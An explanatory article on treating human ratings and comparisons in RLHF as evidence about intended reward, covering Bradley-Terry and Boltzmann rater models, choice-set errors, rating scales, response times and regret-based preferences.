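# Interpreting Human Feedback as Evidence of Intended Values in Preference Learning

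## How ratings and comparisons become a reward model

In preference learning, a machine learning system works out what people want from their judgments instead of from a goal written by a programmer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of leading chatbots have used extensively since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Raters, also called annotators, labellers or evaluators, look at a system's outputs and either say which of two they prefer (a comparison) or place a single output on a scale (a rating). The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these labels, then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

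Developers collect labels to learn what people intend the system to do. The labels do not contain this intention, so developers have to infer it, and the correct inference depends on how the rater arrived at each label.

### One comparison, from rater to trained system

Suppose a user pastes a twelve-page rental contract into a chatbot and asks how much notice a tenant has to give. The contract requires two months. The developer has the chatbot write two answers. Answer A states in one line that the tenant must give two months' notice in writing. Answer B is longer and friendlier and includes a draft letter to the landlord, but it gives the notice period as one month. A rater reads both answers, skims the contract and picks B.

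The question a rater answers depends on the instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training method it later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, asked them to infer what the user meant, and told them to skip a task if it was very unclear. It told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in the final evaluations. A rater has some excuse for picking B under the training instructions, but much less under the evaluation instructions.

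The question put to raters can reverse the meaning of their choice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. Raters saw two answers at each turn of a conversation and chose the more helpful and honest one, interpreting those words mostly as they saw fit. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the system into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* answer. Choosing an answer therefore counted in its favour in the first dataset but against it in the second. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other.

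The next step turns labels into scores. To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. They took a language model, removed its last layer so that it would output a single number instead of text, and adjusted it until the answers raters preferred tended to score higher than those they rejected. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. In the tenant's case, this step raises B's score and lowers A's. It also tends to raise the scores of other answers that resemble B in length, in warmth or in including a draft letter.

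Converting feedback into training data loses some of what the rater expressed. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which side of the scale the mark fell on (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Ratings often lose detail too. One common method pairs the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one and treats the pair as a comparison.

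Finally, the developer trains the chatbot itself. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The chatbot wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting point. No rater looked at these answers during training. Using the reward model in place of raters makes RLHF affordable, but it also means that training applies any misreading from the labelling stage thousands of times.

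Raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Because training used the same kind of label, this result shows that the system learned to produce what raters pick. It doesn't show whether raters pick what users want.

### Reward function, reward model, intended reward

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and nothing otherwise. Somebody wrote that rule in full, but nobody can do the same for good answers to tenants.

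The rule should still capture the *intended reward*, the reward function that would correctly express what the relevant people want (who those people are is a separate question). Under any plausible version of it, an answer with the right notice period and a draft letter scores higher than both A and B, and A probably scores higher than B, because a tenant who relies on B could give notice too late. The *reward model* is an estimate of the intended reward, fitted to labels.

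The estimate can be wrong because there are too few labels or because the developer has misinterpreted them. Collecting more labels of the same kind fixes only the first problem. For example, labels from another ten thousand raters who skim the contract will make the reward model more confident that B-like answers are good.

The scores also don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that answers written by their own raters scored zero on average. A bad answer can also win a comparison if the other answer is worse.

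### The assumption about the rater

The data records the rater's label but not the intention behind it. To infer the intention from the label, a method needs a *rater model*, which is an assumed probability of each label given what the rater (or whoever the rater speaks for) really wants. Three terms from Bayesian statistics help to show where the inference uses this model.

The *prior* is how plausible each candidate reward function was before the label arrived. The *likelihood* is how probable that label would have been if a given candidate were right, which the rater model supplies. The *posterior* is how plausible each candidate is afterwards. It equals the candidate's prior times its likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all candidates add up to one.

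How much a click changes our estimate of the intended reward depends on what we assume about the rater. Suppose the intended reward for the tenant's question is equally likely to favour A or B. If raters pick the truly better answer nine times in ten, a click on B raises the probability that the intended reward favours B from 50% to 90%. A hurried rater might also pick B 90% of the time when B is better, but pick it 60% of the time when A is better, because the friendly letter is easier to see than the wrong notice period. A click on B from this rater raises the probability only to 0.9 divided by (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

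Most descriptions of RLHF do not present the method this way. The formula that Ouyang and colleagues minimise looks like ordinary curve fitting, with no stated theory of raters. But Lambert derives the same formula from the assumption that a rater's chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Anyone who uses the formula therefore adopts the assumption and applies it equally to the rater who read all twelve pages and the one who read none. The usual procedure also keeps only the single best-fitting reward model, so the result does not separately record whether confidence was 60% or 90%.

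### Is the label a definition or a piece of evidence?

A label can be treated as defining good behaviour, so that good behaviour is whatever raters prefer, or as evidence, possibly misleading, about a reward function that exists independently of the label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) takes roughly the first view when it restricts its scope to methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective".

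*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that started modern RLHF, describes feedback in both ways. It proposes to "use this feedback to define the task", but a few pages later it treats reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", which makes those judgments evidence of the reward.

The definitional view has some merit. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There may be no fact about this beyond what readers prefer, and a developer who overrules them needs a good reason. The view is harder to defend when raters disagree, as they often do. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so if each label defined what is good, many of the definitions would contradict each other. The good answer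 could instead be defined as the one most raters would choose, but then each label is evidence about the majority, and interpreting it requires a rater model. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters had not written the users' prompts, so a rater could misunderstand what a user meant. About 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model were tagged "ambiguous".

As the tenant's contract shows, treating the label as evidence lets the developer do at least three things that the definitional view does not. The developer can *discount* the label, treating it as 60% likely to be right instead of 90% because the rater was in a hurry. The developer can *stay uncertain* and avoid training the chatbot hard on a conclusion barely better than a coin toss. The developer can also *ask again*, this time showing a rater the clause on notice. If that rater is right nine times in ten and picks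 A, the posterior for B falls from 60% to about 14%.

Christiano and colleagues did a rough version of each. Their raters compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The team assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time, so even the most obvious pair had a 5% chance of a wrong label. Without this allowance, a wrong label on an obvious pair would have almost zero probability under the model, and a single one would shift the fitted rewards a long way. The team also trained several reward models, usually three, on different samples of the labels and used the spread between them as a crude measure of uncertainty. They then sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

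The evidential view also has a drawback. Every discount depends on the rater model, so a developer with a wrong model will discard good labels. For example, a developer who assumes that raters are biased toward long answers will mark those answers down even when people wanted the detail.

### Where the method came from

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for working out scores from paired comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model is still the standard one in RLHF. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. In RLHF, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other.

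A second line of work tried to learn rewards by watching people act. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which takes examples of someone performing a task and finds the reward function that the behaviour serves. Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations do not in general determine a single reward function, that they require somebody who can do the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Comparing attempts takes less skill than demonstrating a task. Few people can show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one.

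Two groups independently proposed reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues applied Bayesian inference to comparisons of behaviour, but used simulated raters. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, with real people as raters. The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed in 2022.

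### Human labels in 2026

When developers first trained language models this way, people were the only reliable source of labels, but they no longer are. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer process, alongside training on example answers and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Most new work is now in this area. Such a check needs no rater model, but it is possible only where someone can specify in advance what counts as correct. DeepSeek trained R1, a well-documented reasoning model, at length on checkable problems, then added a last stage that combined those rewards with reward models of general preferences.

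Language models now also do much of the comparing. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. The judge may work from a constitution, which is a written list of principles, or from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in such a constitution.

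According to Lambert, frontier companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This can only be a relative claim, because Lambert also describes human labels that favour long answers and flattery, and such errors do not average out.

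Replacing the human rater with an AI judge doesn't remove the need to infer what people intended. Their intentions still affect the label through the text of the constitution or rubric and through whatever shaped the judge, and somebody still has to assess how well the label tracks them. An AI judge could read all twelve pages of the tenant's contract and catch the wrong notice period, but the contract wouldn't show whether the tenant wanted a draft letter.

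## Reading a choice as evidence about reward

Almost all RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model as its rater model. When a rater chooses between two answers with rewards r₁ and r₂, the model puts the chance of choosing the first at

P(1 over 2) = exp(βr₁) / [exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))]

where exp(x) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. As the second form makes plain, only the gap between the two rewards matters. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the rater picks the better answer. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. At β = 1 the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time if the gap is 1, 88% of the time if it is 2, and over 99% of the time if it is 5.

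The Boltzmann formula covers any number of options:

P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen. With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. A person who chooses in this way is *Boltzmann-rational*.

The standard training loss follows directly. For each comparison, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With β set to 1, that is

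loss = log[1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

Training minimises the sum of these losses. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising labels therefore change the reward model most, whether the model was wrong or the rater made a mistake.

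### Two hypotheses and one click

Imagine a rater who sees a plain, accurate answer (answer 1) and a friendlier but less accurate one (answer 2). The developer considers only two hypotheses. If the rater wants accuracy, the answers have rewards of 2 and 0. If the rater wants friendliness, they have rewards of 0 and 1. The hypotheses are equally plausible at the start, and the rater picks answer 1. As a formula, the posterior for each reward function r is

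P(r | choice) = P(choice | r) × P(r) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor. With β = 1, a rater who wants accuracy picks answer 1 with probability 0.88, and a rater who wants friendliness picks it with probability 0.27. Belief in accuracy therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. With β = 0.2 the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.45, and belief rises only to 0.57.

If the rater had picked answer 2 at β = 1, belief in accuracy would have dropped to 0.14. This change is larger because a rater who wanted accuracy would seldom choose an answer that scores two points lower on it.

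In practice the developer doesn't know β and can't infer it from choices alone. It appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the reward gap, so rewards of 2 and 0 with β = 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 10 and 0 with β = 0.2. A careful rater who finds two answers nearly equal can therefore make the same choices as a careless rater who finds them very different. Kaufmann and colleagues point out in their survey that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning some cases where the developer already knows the rewards. Standard training sets β to 1, so the scale of the learned scores reflects both β and the rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β as the annotators' ability. In a special case where β²σ² = 1, with σ measuring how much rewards vary, annotators label only about 67.5% of pairs correctly.

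### When three clicks are not three pieces of evidence

At β = 1, a pick of answer 1 is 3.3 times as probable under the accuracy hypothesis as under the friendliness hypothesis. Each independent pick of answer 1 multiplies the odds by 3.3, so three picks bring them to about 35 to 1, which gives the accuracy hypothesis a probability of 0.97.

This multiplication is correct only if the picks are independent given the reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) state this condition in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* when they combine several pieces of feedback. Three picks by one rater on the same pair of answers will usually violate it, because a rater who misread answer 2 the first time may misread it again, or may remember the earlier choice. If the rater only repeats the first pick, the second and third add no information and belief should stay at 0.77. If there is an even chance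 that the rater is only repeating the first pick, belief should rise to 0.84.

Raters repeat their own choices less often than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same side in 68% of 75 cases. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would see if raters judged independently each time and gave their usual answer with 80% probability, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A repeated judgement therefore provides some information, but mainly about that rater's usual answer. Repetition averages out momentary inattention but does not correct a lasting misunderstanding.

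Using three different raters helps, though their labels may not be independent either. If a friendly tone sways all three, they will all err in favor of the friendlier response. The standard loss adds up the labels as though each were independent of the rest.

### Why exponentials?

As a model of how people choose, the Boltzmann formula needs a justification beyond being convenient to compute with. Kaufmann and colleagues give one from economics, in which the rater perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever option seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this produces exactly the Boltzmann choice probabilities. If they follow the ordinary bell curve, the result is a slightly different model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

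Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They describe a satisficing person as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice produce the same shortfall. If three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and ε is 0.5, the person averages 1.5. They might pick the best answer 75% of the time and the worst 25%, or split evenly between the best and the middle one.

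Jeon and colleagues choose among these patterns using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. Any other distribution would build in information that the modeller does not have. The result is always a Boltzmann distribution. Here it gives the three answers probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, with β at about 0.83. Each value of ε corresponds to one value of β. β is infinite for a person with no shortfall, zero for one who picks at random, and negative for one who does worse than random.

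The derivation justifies the Boltzmann formula for a modeller who knows the size of a person's errors but nothing about their direction. Developers often know more. If they know that raters tend to miss a wrong date in a warmly written letter, maximum-entropy reasoning requires the model to include that fact, and the plain Boltzmann formula no longer follows.

The formula also has a known flaw when options resemble each other. It satisfies an axiom of Duncan Luce's, that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. If a rater is equally likely to pick an accurate answer or a friendly one, and the developer adds a near-copy of the friendly answer, the predicted chance of picking the accurate answer falls from a half to a third. A real rater who wanted accuracy half the time would still pick it half the time. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues describes a fix by Andreea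 Bobu and others, which models the person as first choosing a kind of behaviour and then one example of it. The problem affects choices from larger sets much more than paired comparisons.

### Options, grounding and a noisy pick

People reveal what they want in many ways besides choosing the better of two answers. Jeon and colleagues propose interpreting most of them as *reward-rational choice*. This interpretation combines a set of options the person chose from, a *grounding* that maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, and a Boltzmann-rational choice among those behaviours. The grounding is necessary because reward functions score behaviour, and a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own. The table gives four cases.

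| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The behaviours themselves |
| Praise or punishment | Praise; punish | Praise: what the robot did. Punish: what the person expected it to do |
| Switching a robot off | Switch off; do nothing | Off: the robot's actions so far, then standing still. Nothing: the robot's full plan |
| A written reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot would do in the training environments under each one |

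Experiments have found that people who praise or punish a robot judge it against their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues reject treating a thumbs up as +1 and a thumbs down as −1. Suppose a robot's behaviour is worth 3. At β = 1, someone who expected 1 will give praise 88% of the time, while someone who expected 4 will do so only 27% of the time. A capable chatbot's answer may therefore get a thumbs down even though it is better than one that got a thumbs up two years earlier.

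Switching a robot off is informative even though the person doesn't say what was wrong. They could have let the robot carry on, so they have in effect compared its plan with standing still and preferred standing still. Both options include everything the robot did before it was switched off, so the choice is no evidence about whether that part was good.

This scheme treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about the goal rather than as its definition. The designer probably chose it because it produced good behaviour in the test environments, and many other reward functions would have done the same. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer's weights for these three goals worked in two training environments, but other weights that worked equally well there sent the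 arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments. Treating the written weights as one observation kept all of these weightings under consideration. A corrected movement and one comparison then ruled out the ones that led to bad behaviour.

Interpreting different kinds of feedback in the same way also makes it possible to compare how much each reveals. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, using simulated grid worlds and a perfectly reliable teacher. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible reward functions most and emergency stops least, because a demonstration implies that the chosen route is at least as good as every other route the teacher could have taken. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the set most, since they can rank any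 behaviour against any other. The order also depends on the task. In a world with lava, emergency stops revealed more than comparisons when queries were randomly timed, because the stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

### When the learner has the wrong options

When feedback is a comparison, the learner knows which options the person was shown. For most other feedback, the learner has to guess the options and can guess wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet on the shelf that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer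 peanuts.

If answer 2 had failed to load in the earlier example, the rater could have picked only answer 1, so that choice would have had probability 1 under either hypothesis. The learner's belief in the accuracy hypothesis should then stay at 0.5, but a learner that assumes both answers were visible would wrongly raise it to 0.77.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in simulated grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers how the person feels about lava and long journeys. They measured *regret*, the reward lost because the robot was wrong about which options the person had. In most trials the error made no difference, and median regret was zero. Regret was concentrated in cases where the robot wrongly assumed the best route was available to the person and also missed some options the person did have. Mean regret in these cases was 2.06, compared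 with 0.23 or less in the two most closely related classes of error, and most of it came from a few trials with very high regret.

Those disasters happen when the person has only bad routes available and picks the least bad, but the robot assumes that several better routes were also available. To the robot, the person seems to have rejected every shorter and safer path in favor of the worst one, so it infers that the person wants long walks through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

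A robot that is wrong about which options a person had does not always do worse as a result. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is exactly zero if the person would pick the same route from the real set and the assumed set, and either set is equally likely to be the real one. This is because swapping the sets turns every harmful error into an equally helpful one. They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. The advice is reasonable but limited, since the peanut robot went wrong by assuming too many. The experiments also drew most option sets at random, whereas real shoppers overlook things for systematic reasons. When the team simulated a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, which is one such systematic pattern, regret was 0.67.

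### Ratings are not comparisons with more detail

A score of 70 out of 100 seems to carry more information than a click, because it indicates how good an answer is as well as which one is better. But using the score requires an account of how the rater turned an opinion into a number. The simplest account treats the score as a direct measurement of reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) fits reward models to ratings from 1 to 10 by minimising the squared difference between the rating and the predicted reward, and uses the Bradley-Terry loss only for comparisons. This suits the paper's simulated raters, who divide the range of rewards into ten equal steps, but real raters have no reason to do so.

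Some people use only the middle of a scale, some use all of it, and some are strict throughout. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this by giving each rater a slope and an offset:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

Many raters give too few ratings for their slope and offset to be estimated well, so Raj pulls each rater's estimates toward the average. The weight on a rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is how uncertain the estimate is. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. Among 1,394 raters in the public PRISM dataset, this reduced the typical error in predicting a 0–100 rating from 25.5 points to 23.3. Data on a rater's age, region, education and politics could not replace their own past ratings.

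The correction left the predicted order of any one rater's answers unchanged, as it must when slopes are positive. This is the main argument for comparisons, since a rater's personal offset applies to both answers and cancels out. But the offset may contain information. A rater with a low average may be a strict marker or may have found the answers worse, and Raj's formula treats both cases the same way.

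Scales with a few labelled steps raise a further problem, because the rater has to decide where each step begins (the *cut-points*). If one rater gives a thumbs up to any answer with a reward above 0 and another only to answers above 1.5, they will give opposite labels to an answer with a reward of 1, even though they agree about its quality. The steps can also differ in width, so the move from 3 to 4 may reflect a much larger improvement than the move from 4 to 5.

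Graded comparisons such as "slightly better" have cut-points too. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proposes to fix one by telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, this corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. The definition makes the label usable as a number, but it also changes the question from what the rater prefers to what the rater thinks other people prefer. Weak preferences may also be too noisy for a precise definition to help much. In the three-day experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the team kept only those marked "much better" for its tests.

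### What response time adds

How long a rater takes to choose could indicate how strongly they prefer one option, without a rating scale. Psychologists often describe a choice as a *drift-diffusion* process, in which noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the reward gap is larger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a version in which the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. With the threshold set to 1, this version predicts the following, in arbitrary units of time.

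| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 4, because the rater picks the better option nearly every time in both cases. But the rater decides in half the time when the gap is 4. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) concludes that a reward model cannot, in general, adapt to a new rater from a handful of examples using choices alone, but can with response times as well.

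Both results assume that people decide by drift-diffusion, and Sawarni and colleagues simulated the response times in all their experiments. Real response times have been less helpful. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trained the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for faster choices. With simulated times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. With times from 227 crowdworkers who compared chatbot answers, response time was not a useful signal. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked much better and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

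The team's explanation is that these crowdworkers also had to record reasons and sub-scores, which lengthened the measured times. A simpler task might give a cleaner signal. Even then, time spent on a long document is mostly reading time. A quick click may come from a rater with a clear preference or from one who did not read the document.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

All the difficulties so far could in principle come from having too little data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what would remain uncertain about the reward with infinite data. Their ideal rater is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, compares behaviours by total reward, and judges every possible pair repeatedly.

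In that case the answer is encouraging. Repeated judgements reveal the exact percentage of times that one behaviour beats another, and the Bradley-Terry formula can be run backwards:

reward gap = log[P / (1 − P)] / β

If one behaviour wins 88.1% of its comparisons with another at β = 1, its total reward is 2 points higher. Converting every pair's win rate this way gives the difference in reward between any two behaviours, so ideal comparisons determine the total reward of each behaviour up to a single constant added to all of them. The constant does not change which behaviour is best.

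Comparing whole behaviours does not determine how the total reward is divided among steps. If later rewards are not discounted, a reward function that gives a robot one point for crouching and subtracts it when the robot stands up produces the same totals as one that ignores crouching. Comparing fragments removes this ambiguity too, because a fragment can end while the robot is still crouching.

The size of a reward gap can be inferred from how often a rater prefers the better behaviour only because the rater sometimes makes mistakes. A rater who never erred would prefer the better behaviour every time, whether the gap was 0.1 or 100, so their choices would reveal only the order. Knowing the order is not enough to choose between options with uncertain outcomes. For example, if the worst, middle and best outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, an even gamble between the worst and best is better than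 a guaranteed middle outcome. If they are worth 0, 1 and 1.5, the guaranteed outcome is better, even though the order is the same.

Estimates of how much better one answer is than another are only as reliable as the assumed pattern of rater mistakes. Suppose answer X beats Y 73% of the time, and Y beats Z 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model implies that X beats Z 88% of the time. A linear model, in which the win rate rises in a straight line with the reward gap, implies 96%. A developer could find out which model is closer by having many raters judge all three pairs, but large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

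Chatbot training also falls short of the ideal because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. The scores for each prompt therefore include their own unknown constant, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a legal answer need not mean that the poem is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that the theory allows comparisons across prompts, and shows that these would have larger reward gaps on average, which should make the labels more accurate. It is unclear, however, whether a rater can sensibly compare a poem with legal advice.

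Even perfect data from one setting provides no evidence about situations that never arise there. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback in a single environment can fit several reward functions that recommend different behaviour elsewhere. A robot trained in rooms without stairs could receive a million flawless comparisons without learning how bad it is to fall down stairs. If raters compare something other than total reward, such as regret (how far each behaviour fell short of the best one available), running the formula backwards recovers differences in that quantity instead.

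## What the rater is comparing: results so far, quality of decisions, or expected future

The Bradley-Terry formula uses one number for each option but doesn't specify what the number measures. This hardly matters when a rater compares two finished pieces of work, but raters often judge something unfinished, such as a two-second clip of a robot, half a mathematical argument or one turn in a long conversation. They might then judge what the system has achieved so far, how good its decisions were, or how things seem likely to turn out. The same preference is evidence of different intentions depending on which of these the rater judged.

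### Two clips with equal scores

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal five steps away and receives a reward of −1 for every step. A rater compares two clips that start from this position. In the first, the robot takes two steps toward the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip.

The *partial return* of a clip is the sum of the rewards within it. Each clip contains two steps, so each has a partial return of −2. A rater model based on partial return therefore predicts that raters will choose each clip equally often.

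*Regret* measures how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best possible ones. When every action has a predictable result, the formula is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that perfect play would earn from a given position onward. Five steps from the goal, V is −5. The closer clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other clip ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them. If raters prefer lower regret and β is 1, they pick the closer clip about 98% of the time.

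Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model and illustrated it with a similar pair of clips. In another of their examples, one car speeds toward a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and a second car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The second car is penalised for the scrape and the first has not yet been penalised, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

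Partial return and regret can also differ because of luck. When results depend on chance, regret compares the average result of each action with that of the best action. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket therefore has a high partial return but also positive regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision. If a rater picks that clip because of the money, a learner that assumes the regret model will infer that buying tickets is a good decision.

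The models agree when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because V(start) is then the same for both clips and V(end) is zero. They disagree most in tasks such as chess or a race against the clock, where the reward is constant until the end.

### Which quantity people used in a delivery game

To find out which quantity people judge by, Knox and colleagues needed raters with a known reward function, so they taught them one. They recruited 143 people online and had them drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The team dropped anyone who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

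The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically assigned the actual choice a probability of about 56%, and partial return about 54%, both only slightly better than a coin toss's 50%. The team had selected many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap between them could be smaller for ordinary clips.

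A more flexible model gives separate weights to the value of the starting position, the reward within the clip and the value of the final position. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The weights fitted to people's preferences were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People counted the value of the van's final position almost as much as the reward it earned on the way, but they made only about half the correction for its starting position that regret would make.

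The choice of model also affected how the learner drove. With between about 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but the partial return model did so only when later comparisons were included. When trained on the first 1,437 comparisons alone, it scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, while the regret model scored 0.999.

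This failure came from the choice of clips. Both clips in each of those pairs contained the same number of moves, so adding a constant to the reward for every move didn't change any prediction. A large enough constant makes the reward for a move positive instead of negative, and the best plan is then to drive around forever. Adding pairs in which one clip finished early fixed the problem. The large gap therefore shows the importance of choosing the right clips as much as it supports using regret.

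The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is harder in fields they don't know. The learner also has to estimate V for each candidate reward function, which in principle means solving the whole task again each time. In simulations where the learner used the wrong model, interpreting regret-based choices as partial return did less harm than interpreting partial-return choices as regret-based.

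### When regret looks like reward

Most developers assume that raters compare partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what developers learn from the preferences if raters judge by regret instead.

Training assigns each step a number so that the clips' totals predict the raters' choices. In the robot example, raters pick the closer clip 98% of the time, so the two totals have to differ by 4. Assigning 0 to each step toward the goal and −2 to each step away fits these choices. The true reward is −1 for every step in either direction. The learned numbers are instead the *optimal advantage*, which is how much worse a step is than the best step available.

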